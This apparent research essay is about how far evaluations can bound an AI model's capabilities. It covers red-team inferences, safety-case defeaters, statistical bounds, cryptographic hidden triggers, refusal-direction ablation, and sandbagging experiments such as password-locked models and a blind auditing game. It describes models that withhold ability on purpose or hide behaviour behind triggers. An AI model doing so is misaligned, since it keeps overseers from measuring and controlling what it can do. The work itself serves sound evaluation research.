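Training a model on human demonstrations can fail to bring out its full ability. The demonstrations teach it to work as a person would, which may not be its own best approach. On RE-Bench, a suite of AI research tasks, AI agents checked their scores about eight times as often as the human participants did, so copying the humans might have made them worse. There may also be too few demonstrations to teach the skill. In 2024 Clymer and colleagues called training on demonstrations the gold standard for inability arguments, but said the assumptions behind it were not well understood.

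### A red team that fails

Suppose a developer wants to claim that lone attackers without expert training could not use its model to break into a water company's control system. Its analysts estimate that at most 40 such people will seriously try in the next six months, for ten hours a week each, or 10,400 hours in total. The attackers would have to use the public version of the model, which refuses many requests and which the developer monitors.

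The developer hires a red team of 100 full-time contractors to stand in for the attackers, the same size as the hypothetical team in the Redwood analysis. They work for three months, or 52,000 hours in total. They have security training, a helpful-only version of the model, permission to fine-tune it, and a practice copy of the control system that shows immediately whether an attack has worked. They try every published method, but never break in using the model.

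The attackers would therefore probably fail too during those six months, because the red team could do anything they could, with more time and better access. The red team doesn't need to have found the model's true limit, but it does need to have tested carefully. Meta's original test of GPT-4 Turbo would not have qualified, because the model was tested without reasoning or tools, a restriction no attacker would accept.

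A smaller group of attackers could still succeed by luck. The inference also depends on the practice system being no harder to attack than the real one, on the contractors trying as hard as someone with a grudge would, and on the analysts having counted the attackers correctly. If one of the 40 used to work at a water company, that person may know something the red team doesn't.

The inference fails for several reasons once the weights are published. Attackers can remove the refusals and fine-tune the model without anyone watching, and they have an indefinite period to do so instead of six months. They can also use whatever methods open-model developers invent. The Redwood analysis points out that a red team can read those developers' published methods as soon as lone attackers can, and so can stay ahead of them by testing again. But the developer can no longer withdraw the model, so if the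 red team finds a dangerous new method a year after release, it can only warn people.

### Safety margins and repeated tests

While the weights remain secure, a method invented after a test is less of a problem for the bound that the test established. The Redwood analysis suggests treating a changing deployment as a series of short periods in which nothing important changes. Evaluators test under conservative assumptions about present conditions and repeat the tests as methods improve, so each result is an upper bound that holds for a limited time.

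Developers who sign the EU's voluntary code of practice for advanced AI models similarly agree, under the European Commission's *Safety & Security Chapter*, to run lighter evaluations throughout a model's life, in addition to a full assessment before release. They choose the trigger points for the lighter evaluations, which can depend on time, training compute, the computing power available to the running model, or who has access to it.

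Some companies cannot keep to such a schedule. Lee, Zhu and colleagues (2026) observe in *A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems* that many products run on another company's model, which may change without notice. The version in use may therefore no longer be the one that passed the tests.

Because abilities can also grow between tests, developers need a safety margin, meaning evidence that the model is well short of the dangerous ability. Clymer and colleagues suggest measuring it with easier versions of the task. For hacking, these might include exploiting a flaw that someone has pointed out, finding and exploiting one in a small program, and breaking into a practice network. If the model can do only the easiest of these, the margin is the difference in difficulty between that task and attacking a real target. According to the law firm Gilbert + Tobin, the EU code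 requires developers to quantify their safety margin before release, accounting for gaps and limitations in their evaluations.

Buhl and colleagues' illustrative safety case includes a buffer for a year of improvements in prompting and scaffolding (the software around a model that gives it tools and manages its steps). A second buffer covers additional training with about a tenth of the original compute. Once progress uses up the buffers, the developer has to prepare a new case.

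It is hard to decide how much margin is enough, because that depends on how much further elicitation could raise the score. With a danger threshold of 0.50 on the buffer-overflow tests, GPT-4 Turbo's original score would have looked safely low, but Project Naptime later took the model past 0.50 on a single try. Meta's practical conclusion still held because real hacking was much harder than the tests. A margin in task difficulty therefore seems much safer than a margin in points on one suite.

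### Ways the argument can fail

Safety engineers call a reason to doubt part of a safety case a defeater. Goemans and colleagues list eight for their template, and suggest replies to most of them:

| Why the argument might fail | Suggested reply |
|---|---|
| A new kind of attack does harm before monitoring catches it | None worked out |
| The developer is reluctant to shut down a profitable model | None worked out |
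| Governments keep some attack methods secret | Work with national security agencies |
| Evaluators choose tasks that the model does badly on | Have outsiders check the tasks |
| Separate scores miss what several skills can do together | Have outsiders check the tasks and thresholds |
| Other people find better elicitation methods and keep them secret | Set cautious thresholds |
| Attackers have better training data than the evaluators | Set cautious thresholds |
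| A sudden jump in ability lets the model resist fine-tuning | Check whether the model fits the trend of earlier ones |

Barrett, Fox and colleagues (2025) add a checklist of questions about the reasoning itself in *Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases*. An inability argument can be circular, for example, if it relies on a test whose designers assumed that AI systems lack the ability. It can also use a word inconsistently, so that "uplift" means something stricter in the top claim than in the test report. The team may also have picked an unusually hard proxy task, in which case it should switch to an easier one.

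A company that writes a safety case for its own product has an obvious interest in concluding that the product is safe. Barrett and colleagues compare the company to a defence lawyer, whose bias does little harm as long as there is a prosecutor. They recommend that the authors look for flaws in their own draft first, followed by colleagues who didn't work on it, and then outsiders.

Small doubts also add up quickly. Barrett and colleagues examined a fragment of the template's monitoring branch that holds only if all seven of its parts hold. If the parts are independent, 95% confidence in the whole fragment requires 99.3% confidence in each part, because 0.993^7 is about 0.95. With 95% confidence in each part, confidence in the whole would be only about 70%. They doubt that anyone could reach 99.3% on questions such as whether executives would shut down a profitable model. Several independent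 lines of evidence for the same claim would help, but the fragment doesn't have them.

An outside review found some of these weaknesses in Google DeepMind's argument that its Gemini 2.5 Pro could not cause severe harm by scheming, which means covertly pursuing goals its developers didn't intend. In DeepMind's view, such harm would require both the stealth of a top human expert and a basic awareness of the model's own situation, and tests suggested that the model did not meet these requirements. Barrett, Bloomfield and colleagues (2026), in *Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case*, spent about four person-months reviewing the argument. They judged that the results moderately supported the claim that the model couldn't reliably do the test tasks, but only weakly supported the claim that it lacked those abilities in deployment.

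Part of the problem was that the reviewers could not tell whether "the model" included tools and long-term memory, which of Google's roughly 185,000 employees might use it, or how long the argument was meant to hold.

They also questioned whether severe harm requires stealth. In July 2024 a faulty update from the security company CrowdStrike crashed 8.5 million Windows computers, though nobody had hidden anything. DeepMind could reply that this was an accident, and that someone causing it deliberately might have needed stealth to get the update approved. Still, an inability argument can fail even when its test results are correct, if the harm doesn't require the ability that the evaluators tested.

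*Understanding as an Explicit and Assessable Component of Frontier AI Safety Decisions* (2026) goes further, in a safety case that builds on DeepMind's. It notes that both inability claims rest on the same kind of proxy test, and that tools, memory and accumulated context might give a deployed system stealth that the tested model lacked. It argues that there is a strong case for dropping the inability branch and relying on safeguards.

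### Declaring the assumptions

Although Barnett and Thiergart are sceptical of upper bounds, they have proposed conditions under which a regulator could accept one. In *Declare and Justify* (2024) they argue that developers should publish the assumptions behind their evaluations, justify them, and submit the justifications to outside experts. If the experts find them inadequate, development should stop. For existing models, three assumptions matter most:

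- The evaluators have considered all the relevant ways in which the model could cause harm.
- A model that fails the proxy tasks cannot do the dangerous task.
- Elicitation has brought out enough of the model's ability.

Barnett and Thiergart again treat misuse by people as the easier case, in which developers may be able to justify all three assumptions. They don't see how anyone could justify them for a model that acts on its own, partly because it might be able to cause harm without any of the skills the proxy tasks test.

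Policies that rely on early warning signs need further assumptions. A developer may plan to stop training when a model shows a lesser ability that is expected to appear before the dangerous one. This works only if the lesser ability does appear first, and if enough training separates the two for the developer to run a test in between. Barnett and Thiergart say that nobody can predict how large that gap will be, or whether there will be one.

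Most current inability arguments would probably struggle to meet this standard. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) concludes that tests cannot yet rule out a given harmful capability, and that the worst behaviour evaluators find is typically only a lower bound on the worst a model could do.

### Probabilistic ceilings

Goemans and colleagues treat the claims in their template as either true or false, but suggest attaching probabilities to them in future. Some researchers who design evaluations want to make the whole upper bound on capability probabilistic. They accept that no suite can rule out a capability under every elicitation method people might later invent. They would instead forecast a range for what the model could do after a given amount of further effort, and treat the model as dangerous if the top of the range crossed a threshold.

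Suppose evaluators spend $1 million and ten person-years on elicitation, and the model reaches 30% on a suite where 60% would signal danger. They forecast what an attacker could achieve with ten times the budget and a year of newer methods, based on how the score rose as they spent more. Their best guess is 40%, with a 95% chance that the true figure is below 55%, so the model passes. If that upper bound were 65% instead, the model would fail, even though its highest observed score was 30%.

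Sceptics reply that such numbers may be little more than expert intuition. To improve on intuition, researchers would need to know how scores rise with elicitation effort and check their past forecasts against later results. Supporters answer that researchers can find out whether this is possible by collecting the data. If scores followed no reliable curve, that would be a reason for more caution.

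The evidence so far is mixed. Performance on the two simulated computer networks rose steadily with larger computing budgets, which is the sort of curve a forecaster needs. But one who relied on GPT-4 Turbo's plateau with Meta's original prompt would have missed the better results Project Naptime got from the same model.

Even a reliable 95% bound would be much too weak for the worst harms. In Buhl and colleagues' illustrative safety case, a risk is unacceptable if the system has at least a one in ten million chance per year of causing an event that kills 1,000 or more people. Suppose there is a 5% chance that the ceiling is wrong, and that a model above the ceiling would have a one in a thousand chance of causing such an event in a year. The overall risk is 0.05 × 0.001, or one in 20,000, which is 500 times the limit. For catastrophic harms, a developer would therefore need other safeguards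 as well as the ceiling. A 95% bound may be enough by itself for lesser harms, such as a modest increase in online fraud, where society could tolerate being wrong one time in twenty.

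## What a finite number of failures proves

The 95% bound in that example came from a forecast of how scores rise with effort. An evaluator can also calculate one directly from a run of failures, but this requires an assumption too, because infinitely many functions agree on any finite set of tests.

Suppose a model fails all 1,000 problems in a multiplication suite. It may be unable to multiply, but a program that outputs 0 for those 1,000 problems and multiplies every other pair of numbers correctly would also fail them all. So would a program that multiplies only when asked in French. Most people would dismiss these alternatives, probably rightly, based on what they believe about the programs that training tends to produce. The test results alone give no reason to dismiss them. Every upper bound based on tests needs some assumption of this kind, and the bound depends heavily on which one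 the evaluator makes.

### Independent attempts

The simplest assumption is that every attempt has the same probability of success, p, and that the attempts are independent, like tosses of a biased coin. The chance of n failures in a row is then (1 − p)^n. An evaluator who sees n failures can reject every value of p that would make such a run less than 5% likely. The largest value left solves (1 − p)^n = 0.05, which gives

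p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n).

The natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3, so for more than a few dozen attempts the bound is very close to 3/n, which statisticians call the rule of three. The rule is best known from medicine, where a small trial may produce no serious side effects. *Confidence intervals for maximum unseen probabilities, with application to sequential sampling design* (2026) credits a 1983 article by Hanley and Lippman-Hand with the classic warning that seeing no such events doesn't mean the risk is zero.

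After 200 failures, the bound is 1.5% per attempt. If p were 1.5%, the chance of 1,000 attempts all failing would be 0.05^5, or about one in 3.2 million. So 200 failures can't rule out that the model would almost certainly succeed for someone who tries 1,000 times and can recognise a success.

To keep that person's chance of success below 1%, p has to be below about one in 100,000, and establishing this takes about 298,000 failures. To hold any other attacker to the same 1% limit, an evaluator needs roughly 300 failures for every attempt the attacker can make. At $10 a run, the average cost of AISI's longest hacking runs, 298,000 attempts at a single task would cost about $3 million.

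The 95% means that if evaluators used this method on many models, their bound would be too low at most one time in twenty. It isn't the probability that this model's p is below 1.5%, which also depends on how plausible a higher p was before the test.

*What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* (Kaur, 2026) accounts for those earlier beliefs by calculating how far a clean result should shift the odds. AdvBench, a widely used safety suite, has 520 harmful requests. If a model produces no harmful output on any of them, the 95% bound on its harm rate is 0.57%, or about one in 174. Suppose a risky model would produce harmful output on 1% of such requests and an acceptable one on 0.5%, and the evaluator starts with even odds between them. The clean result moves the odds to about 14 to 1 in favour of the acceptable model. If the two rates are 0.1% and 0.05% instead, the same result moves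 the odds only to about 1.3 to 1.

Kaur concludes that critics who dismiss safety benchmarks go too far, since a few hundred prompts are quite informative about common harms, though nearly useless for rare ones. Suppose a model has either a risky harm rate or half that rate. If the risky rate is below about 1.4 in 100,000, then even a test of 100,000 prompts that finds no harm less than doubles the odds that the model is the safer one. Catastrophic harms may well be that rare.

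### Which attempts the bound covers

The bound applies only to further attempts of the same kind. For example, a bound calculated from GPT-4 Turbo's failures with Meta's original buffer-overflow prompt could have been correct for that prompt but useless for predicting how the model would do with Project Naptime's prompt and tools.

Kaur imagines a model that does harm only on a kind of input that almost never appears in the tests but makes up nearly all of its real use. A clean test result therefore puts no limit on harm in real use unless the evaluator assumes some link between the two sets of inputs. In a comparison with 9,089 real user queries, prompts from AdvBench and another safety suite were more than three times as similar to each other as to the real queries. But those queries came from ordinary users, and the suites may resemble real attacks more closely. Kaur knows of no large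 public collection of attacks that could settle this.

It also matters whether the 200 failures came from one problem or from 200 different ones. When each attempt is on a different problem, the 1.5% bounds the average success rate over the whole pool. If the model always solved one problem in a hundred and never solved the others, a random sample of 200 problems would include none of the solvable ones 13% of the time. An attacker who can choose what to attack may care only about the solvable ones.

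Many suites also contain groups of prompts written from the same template, and a model that fails on one prompt in a group will often fail on the others. A standard correction divides the number of prompts by 1 + (m − 1)ρ, where m is the size of each group and ρ is the correlation between results within a group. For 520 prompts in groups of 25 with ρ = 0.1, the divisor is 3.4, so the suite is equivalent to about 153 independent prompts, and the bound rises from 0.57% to roughly 2%.

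Independence is easier to arrange in a simulator. *CORE-RL* (2026) applies the same formula to software that controls a simulated machine. There, about 45 runs without a failure put the failure rate below 5% with 90% confidence.

Trials by skilled human testers are the hardest to count. An expert who tries 100 prompts, each based on the last reply, has in Kaur's view run one trial, since a single wrong idea could ruin all 100. But that one trial can be strong evidence. If the expert would succeed against 90% of dangerous models and 10% of acceptable ones, a single failed attempt shifts the odds ninefold toward the model being acceptable. A fixed set would need roughly 4,400 prompts to shift the odds as much for a harm that a dangerous model causes once in 1,000 prompts.

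To use this argument, an evaluator has to measure the 90% figure by running the same campaign against models known to have the ability. According to Kaur, AI companies routinely build such reference models but almost never report how often their testers succeed against them. Publishing these success rates would probably support a claimed ceiling better than adding thousands of prompts.

### A known limit on internal states

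If evaluators know the maximum number of internal states a system can have, a finite suite can establish exactly what the system does on every possible input, without relying on probabilities. The mathematician Edward Moore showed this in 1956 with thought experiments in which an experimenter can press a sealed machine's buttons and see its outputs. *Testing Software Design Modeled by Finite-State Machines* (Chow, 1978) describes a practical method for software.

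One example is a turnstile that accepts two inputs, a coin and a push. It starts locked, and a push does nothing until someone inserts a coin. The next push lets one person through and locks it again. A second coin inserted before that push has no effect. The turnstile has two states, and a push is enough to tell them apart.

Chow's method is to reach every state, try every input from there, and then use inputs that tell the states apart to check where the machine ended up. For the turnstile this takes just three tests, each on a freshly reset machine:

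- After push, push, both pushes should fail.
- After coin, coin, push, the push should work.
- After coin, push, push, only the earlier push should work.

Chow's theorem guarantees that if a machine has at most two states and passes this finite suite of tests, it will behave like the turnstile on all of the infinitely many possible sequences of coins and pushes.

The proof holds only if the machine has at most two states. A faulty turnstile that stores credit for a second coin needs three states, for zero, one and two coins of credit. It passes all three tests, but after coin, coin, push, push it lets two people through. To catch every faulty machine with three states, Chow's method inserts one arbitrary input before the final check, which gives six tests, including the one that exposes this fault. Each further possible state doubles the number again. Allowing for ten extra states takes 3,072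 tests, and allowing for 30 takes more than three billion.

With more than two inputs, the number grows faster, because each extra state multiplies it by the number of inputs. *Conformance Testing of Mealy Machines Under Input Restrictions* (2022) calls this exponential growth unavoidable.

In Moore's example, a combination lock with a six-digit code needs only six states, one for each number of correct digits entered so far, from zero to five. Until someone completes the code, it behaves exactly like a broken lock that never opens. A tester who knows only that the lock has at most six states can't rule out any of the million possible codes without trying it, so proving that the lock never opens takes at least a million key presses. A seventh digit would add only one state but multiply that minimum by ten.

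A language model that shows an ability only after a certain phrase is much like this lock. With a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens, there are 10^20 possible four-token phrases. Real models have a limited number of states, but far too many to test them all. If a model always picks its most probable token, running it on every text that fits into its window would settle what it can do by itself. But a million-token window fits 10^5,000,000 different texts, more than any computer will ever be able to run. Gross, Agrawal and colleagues (2024), in *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability*, ran small transformers on every possible input, and the longest inputs they could feasibly cover had four tokens from a vocabulary of 64, which makes about 16.8 million inputs.

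A tester also cannot measure the number of states from outside. Chow leaves the estimate to human judgement. In three trials of the method, on graphics, process-control and telephone software, he assumed there were no extra states. The graphics program, with seven states and 18 inputs, took about 400 tests, which exposed eight errors.

In *New Fault Domains for Conformance Testing of Finite State Machines*, Vaandrager and Melse (2024) consider a small limit on extra states unrealistic, because adding a single yes-or-no variable to a program can double its states. They assume instead that every state of the machine can be reached by a sequence from a known list followed by at most k arbitrary inputs. They prove that several existing methods, including Chow's, already catch every faulty machine in this larger class. For example, the six turnstile tests also expose faulty machines with four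 or five states, provided that each state is at most one input away from the start or from the state after one coin.

This assumption is closer to what AI evaluators seem to have in mind when they generalise from a suite: that a model won't behave completely differently on a prompt that differs only slightly from the ones they tried. But to cover every continuation of just two tokens, they would have to run 10 billion tests for each prompt in the suite, and many jailbreaks are much longer.

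### Abilities behind a rare trigger

*Fundamental Limits of Black-Box Safety Evaluation* (Srivastava, 2026) adds statistics to the combination lock. The paper concerns models that behave differently when an input contains some trigger that is rare in the tests but common in real use. Such a trigger can arise without anyone planting it. For example, a company might test a self-driving car almost entirely on clear roads, then sell it to someone who lives where it snows all winter.

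Let ε be the share of test inputs that contain the trigger and δ the share of real inputs that do. L is the difference in average harm between inputs with and without it, on a scale from 0 to 1. A passive evaluator draws m test inputs at random and uses the model's answers to estimate its average harm in real use. Srivastava proves that for any method of estimation there is some model for which the expected error is at least

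(δL/4) × (1 − ε)^m.

Suppose the trigger appears in one test input in 10,000 but in half of all real inputs, and always causes the maximum harm, so L = 1. After 1,000 tests, the formula gives an average error of at least 0.125 × 0.905, or about 11 percentage points.

The proof compares two models. One is safe, and the other gives the same answers except when the input contains the trigger. There is a 90% chance that none of the 1,000 tests contains the trigger. The evaluator then sees identical answers from both models and has to give both the same estimate, but the true harm is 0% for the safe model and 50% for the other. An estimate of 25% is wrong by 25 points for both, and any other estimate is further off for one of them. Since the tests miss the trigger 90% of the time, the expected error for at least one model is about 23 points. Srivastava's formula gives half of that because the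 formal proof uses a more general argument that loses a factor of two.

The argument also works if the trigger reveals an ability. An evaluator who has never seen the trigger can't distinguish a model that lacks the ability from one that shows it only when triggered. If the trigger appears in one test input in 1,000, finding it takes 1,000 tests on average, and a 95% chance of finding it requires about 3,000. This is the rule of three in reverse, since 3/3,000 is 0.001.

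An adaptive evaluator can use any input and choose each one in light of earlier answers. This is no help against Srivastava's next construction, which scatters the triggers over all possible inputs at random, so that every new question has the same chance ε of hitting one. The expected error is then at least

(εL/4) × (1 − mε).

This bound contains ε instead of δ, which makes it much weaker. If the triggers are scattered at random, real users will seldom hit them either. With the same numbers as before, the guaranteed error falls from 11 percentage points to about 0.002. An evaluator could ignore an error of that size unless each case were catastrophic.

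Srivastava uses cryptography to make triggers that are common in real use but that evaluators can't find. A trapdoor one-way function is easy to compute but practically impossible to reverse without a secret called a trapdoor. Each input to the model has two parts, and the model misbehaves only if applying the function to one part gives the other. Someone with the trapdoor can take any output of the function and find a part that produces it, so every real input could be a trigger. An evaluator with realistic computing power and no trapdoor has practically no chance of finding even one.

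The evaluator must also be unable to compute the function in the forward direction. Otherwise, as Srivastava points out, the evaluator could pick one part at random and calculate the other. A developer testing its own model has the weights and might be able to extract the function from them, so the theorem is most relevant to outsiders who can only send prompts. The theorem also assumes that trapdoor functions exist, which cryptographers believe but haven't proved.

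All three theorems describe the worst case, and their proofs use models built to defeat the test. Srivastava says the results don't imply that typical trained models hide anything in this way. The proofs apply exactly only if a model gives no sign of its hidden behaviour on any input without the trigger. A model that learned to write working exploits in ordinary training would probably show related skills elsewhere, such as explaining the flaws it can exploit. So the theorems refute the claim that prompts and answers alone can guarantee the absence of an ability in every possible model, but they don't establish how likely a particular model is to have a hidden ability.

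### Proofs from the weights

Access to a model's internals might allow evaluators to detect a trigger without knowing what it is. Srivastava considers a probe, which is a small program that reads a model's internal values and guesses whether a trigger is present. Its quality, γ, is the share of triggers it catches plus the share of ordinary inputs it correctly passes, minus 1. To estimate the average harm to within e, with probability of failure at most η, Srivastava's theorem asks for

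18/(γ²e²) × ln(12/η)

samples from the tests and as many from real use. If the probe is right 90% of the time on both kinds of input, γ is 0.8. An estimate within five percentage points, at 95% confidence, then takes about 62,000 samples of each.

This is weaker support for looking inside the model than it appears. The evaluators in the other theorems had no samples of real use. With about 740 such samples and the ability to judge the model's answers, they could average the harm and get the same accuracy without a probe. The proof also uses the test samples to measure how harmful the triggered behaviour is, which can't work if the tests contain almost no triggers. A probe would be more useful for flagging inputs in real use when nobody can easily judge the answers, but someone has to build a reliable one first.

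Formal proofs offer stronger evidence. Gross and colleagues trained 151 one-layer transformers to output the largest of four numbers between 0 and 63. Testing a network on all 16.8 million possible inputs proves its accuracy without any assumptions about untested inputs. The networks' average accuracy was 99.92%.

The researchers then looked for shorter proofs by working out how the networks do the task. When a number in the list goes up by one, the network gives it about 3.4 times as much attention, and the network copies the number that gets the most. Part of this explanation let Gross and colleagues check only lists with at most three different numbers and infer a guarantee for the rest. They proved an average accuracy of at least 95.3% with about a four-millionth of the computation. Proofs that used even less computation gave much looser guarantees, mostly 70% or lower and in some cases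 close to zero. *Evaluating Explanations* (2025) describes this trade-off between tight bounds and short proofs as inherent in the method, though a more accurate explanation of the network improves both.

These guarantees are lower bounds, but the method could also produce upper bounds, because proving that a network gets at least 30% of inputs wrong also proves that it gets at most 70% right. Such a bound would cover the whole set of inputs without any assumption about how training works. But it would limit only average accuracy. A model that fails on all but one input in a billion has an average accuracy of almost zero, and an attacker may need only that one input.

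The networks in these experiments are also tiny. Gross and colleagues found that parts of a network often look like noise even after its main mechanism is known. A proof has to allow for the worst way these parts could combine. With many components, that worst case soon makes the guarantee worthless, even if the actual noise is small.

Researchers can ask for less than a proof. *Estimating the expected output of wide random MLPs more efficiently than sampling* (2026) describes a way to estimate the average output of simple layered networks with random weights by analysing the weights, which takes less computation than running them on many samples. Whether this can work for trained networks, or for adversarially chosen networks like those in Srivastava's proofs, is an open question, and it may require a record of the training as well as the final weights.

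### Experiments on a network's internals

In *Same behavior, different mechanism*, He, Wu and colleagues (2026) give a general theory of what finite experiments can establish about how a network computes. For any claim about a network, they take the most similar network for which the claim is false and measure D, the average information each trial gives for telling the two apart. If D is zero, no number of trials can establish the claim. Otherwise, an experiment that always confirms a true claim, and confirms a false one with probability at most α, needs at least ln(1/α)/D trials on average.

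The same formula gives the rule of three. If a model always fails, it takes about 200 trials to establish that its success rate is below 1.5% with α = 0.05. No finite number of failures can establish that the success rate is exactly zero, because that claim is false for models with success rates arbitrarily close to zero, which makes D zero.

Looking inside a network can turn a D of zero into a positive one. He and colleagues built two small networks, one with feedback loops and one without, that respond identically to inputs after a certain delay. No input-output test at that delay can tell them apart, but recording a single internal unit gives odds of 20 to 1 after about 17 trials.

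The researchers also tested seven language models with up to 7.6 billion parameters. Most of their claims concerned attention heads, the components that move information between tokens. A typical claim was that some set of at most two heads carries the answer to a certain type of question. To test it, they copied those heads' outputs from a run on a different question and checked whether the model switched to the other question's answer. They certified 220 of 223 such claims.

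Finding one pair of heads that carries the answer is enough to show that two heads can carry it. Showing that no single head can carry it required ruling out every head, which took about 1,000 interventions per model. Ruling out every pair took between 100,000 and 300,000 interventions per model, because the models had between 56,280 and 165,600 pairs. All 118 of these negative claims passed.

Finite experiments can prove that something is absent if there is a complete list of the places it could be and the list is short enough to check. The heads in a model form such a list. But a claim that a model lacks an ability covers every prompt, and He and colleagues note that there are too many prompts to check even when the weights are public. Their negative claims also concern average success on one type of question, with a threshold such as 90%, so a head that carried the answer on only a few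 unusual prompts would still have counted as ruled out.

Their experiment on refusals is more directly useful to someone testing for dangerous abilities. In five of the models, they certified with 120 to 200 queries that removing a single direction (one pattern across many neurons) from the internal values stops most refusals. The models had refused between 65% and 91% of 572 harmful requests, and afterwards at most 1.4%. If a model scores zero on a suite of dangerous questions because it refused them, and an attacker could get the weights, the score is therefore very weak evidence that the model lacks the ability. Evaluators can remove the direction themselves and run the suite again. If the model then answers every question and still gets them all wrong, they can count those answers as failures.

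## Whether withheld ability can be told from missing ability

Evaluators can see when a model refuses to answer, but a model that sandbags gives ordinary wrong answers, and its score may match that of a weaker model doing its best. Suppose a large new model gets 30% on GPQA, and an older model a tenth of its size also gets 30%. The new model may know no more science than the old one, or it may know far more and be failing on purpose. Its score is evidence of an upper limit on its ability only if the first explanation is correct.

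Sandbagging could arise in several ways. A developer might train a model to fail official tests, much as Volkswagen once hid its cars' high emissions. Training meant to remove a dangerous ability might only suppress it. A model might also underperform to serve a goal of its own, if it can recognise a test, as some models can.

### Models with a known hidden ability

To find out whether an elicitation method works, researchers need a model whose true ability they already know. In *Stress-Testing Capability Elicitation With Password-Locked Models*, Greenblatt, Roger and colleagues (2024) made such models by training them on a strong model's answers when the question included a password and on a much weaker model's answers when it didn't. The score with the password is the known ability, and the researchers then tried to reach that score without the password.

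They count an ability as present if some reasonable prompt brings it out, meaning a prompt that doesn't supply the ability itself. For translating French words, asking the model to act as a professional translator is reasonable, but giving it a French–English dictionary in the prompt is not. The claim that a universal model can do anything needed a similar restriction.

Fine-tuning on one good demonstration was often enough to recover most of the hidden performance on tasks with long answers, such as programming and mathematics. Multiple-choice questions took a few hundred demonstrations, perhaps because a single letter contains much less information than a worked solution. Training on one locked subject usually unlocked the others too, even when each had its own password, but training on a subject that had never been locked did little.

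Poor demonstrations limited what fine-tuning could recover. Locked models trained on answers from a weaker model, Llama 7B, did better than Llama 7B but often stayed far below their scores with the password, however many demonstrations were used. Greenblatt and colleagues point out that this weakens Anthropic's 2024 tests of Claude 3, which relied on demonstrations from an earlier Claude.

Reinforcement learning needs only a way to grade answers, so it is useful when nobody can write good demonstrations. It recovered most of the locked model's hidden programming ability. It did worse on mathematics, where the locked model imitated a model so weak that there were few correct answers to reward.

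In 2025 *The Elicitation Game* introduced a tougher lock called circuit-breaking, in which further training disrupts the model's internal values whenever the password is missing. Prompting still recovered the circuit-broken model's hidden ability on multiple-choice questions, but only fine-tuning recovered it on programming tasks. The study also tested activation steering, which adds a fixed pattern to a model's internal values as it runs, and concluded that it fails. Later work has partly overturned that conclusion.

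### The auditing game

Greenblatt and colleagues knew which models had a hidden ability, but a real evaluator wouldn't. Taylor, Black and colleagues at FAR.AI, Anthropic and the UK's AISI therefore ran a blind test, published in *Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (December 2025).

A red team prepared five models, two of which underperformed unless they received a password. A blue team of three or four people had to identify them. It had the weights, the test transcripts and a small model, Llama-3.1-8B, that it knew to be honest. In the first phase it had 160 person-hours but could not train the models. In the second it had another 80 hours and could train them. To get a model right, the blue team had to put the probability of sandbagging at 90% or more for a sandbagger and at 50% or less for an honest model:

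| Model | Truth | Blue team's probability of sandbagging, without training | With training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Baobab | Honest | 92% | 92% |
| Cedar | Sandbags on many kinds of task | 25% | 96% |
| Maple | Honest | 91% | 49% |
| Oak | Sandbags only on hacking tasks | 93% | 49% |
| Yew | Honest | 95% | 95% |

The blue team classified one of the five models correctly in the first phase and two in the second. Calling all five honest would have got three right. After the first phase, the team was confident that only Cedar should be deployed. The team probably exaggerated its probabilities, because the rules rewarded figures above 90%, but three of the four models it suspected were honest.

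Yew is the clearest example of the problem. It was the same weak, small model that the blue team was using as its honest reference, with extra layers that did nothing. The team expected a model of its apparent size to do better, so when Yew repeated commands that had already failed, they mistook this for sandbagging.

In the second phase, the team trained each model except Yew repeatedly on one transcript of a Claude model solving a problem from a suite. It had no time to train Yew. Training on a single demonstration raised Cedar's scores above those it reached with its password. The team had correctly flagged Oak in the first phase, but in the second it ran out of time before training any model on the hacking tasks and wrongly cleared Oak. When the researchers did this training after the game, one demonstration raised Oak's score on those tasks by about 35 percentage points.

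### Why removing sandbagging is easier than detecting it

The same training also improved some honest models. Baobab gained 10 points on GPQA, and the small reference model gained 10 points on a set of reasoning tasks. An evaluator therefore can't conclude from a 10-point gain that a model was sandbagging.

A model that isn't withholding ability can still show such a gain, for several reasons. Few models perform at their best to begin with, and a demonstration can show a model how to lay out its reasoning or when to call a tool. It can also give the answer away. On tic-tac-toe, most models rose to nearly 100% after one demonstration, because the opponent always played the same way and a model could win by repeating the moves it had seen. The blue team also kept whichever version of each trained model scored best, which favours lucky results.

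Oak's gain of about 35 points was also misleading. Its password raised its score by only 13 points, so the gain would have made its sandbagging look nearly three times as large as it was.

An evaluator has to separate these innocent gains from suspicious ones to detect sandbagging, but can remove it without deciding why the first score was low, by training every model and using the best score. That is usually enough to set a ceiling on what the model can do. If a trained model crosses a danger threshold, its developer needs better safeguards whether the original model was sandbagging or just badly prompted. Detection still matters for other decisions, such as whether to trust the model, or its developer, on tasks that nobody can check.

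Removal worked reliably only when the demonstration came from the task in question. For Cedar, which sandbagged broadly, a demonstration from GPQA also raised the hacking score by 17 points. For Oak, demonstrations from reasoning and programming suites did not raise the hacking score. A safety case might need transfer from other tasks, because evaluators can rarely write a correct demonstration of a catastrophic task.

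The blue team also trained models to stop refusing harmful requests. Refusals almost disappeared, but neither sandbagger's scores improved, and scores on most tasks fell. A safety case that relied on a helpful-only model would have missed the hidden abilities of both Cedar and Oak.

Probes of the models' internals, trained to recognise deception, gave high readings for Cedar on many suites and would have led to better predictions than reading transcripts. But they also gave false alarms on honest models, and the team didn't trust the readings enough to act on them. The game had only two sandbaggers, both made from the same Llama model, and one blue team, which is too few to estimate a detection rate for any of these methods.

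### Recovering ability through a model's internals

Researchers have since found ways to recover locked abilities without retraining the whole model. Le, Tan and Williams-King (2026), in *Reference-Grafting Matches Fine-Tuning at Eliciting Sandbagged Capabilities*, compare a model's internal values when it answers honestly with its values when it sandbags. The difference between the two averages gives a direction, v. If h is the list of internal values at some layer, its position along that direction is the single number h·v. The researchers replace this number with t, the average position in honest runs, and leave everything else alone:

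new h = h − (h·v)v + tv.

In one small Qwen model, the position was about −28 when the model was locked and 68 when it was unlocked. As the researchers increased it from −28 to 68, accuracy stayed low until about 31, or 61% of the way across, and then rose sharply. Setting the position to zero, a common way to switch off a direction, fell short of this threshold and recovered only about a third of the lost accuracy. Adding a fixed amount can also fall short, which may be why activation steering had failed before.

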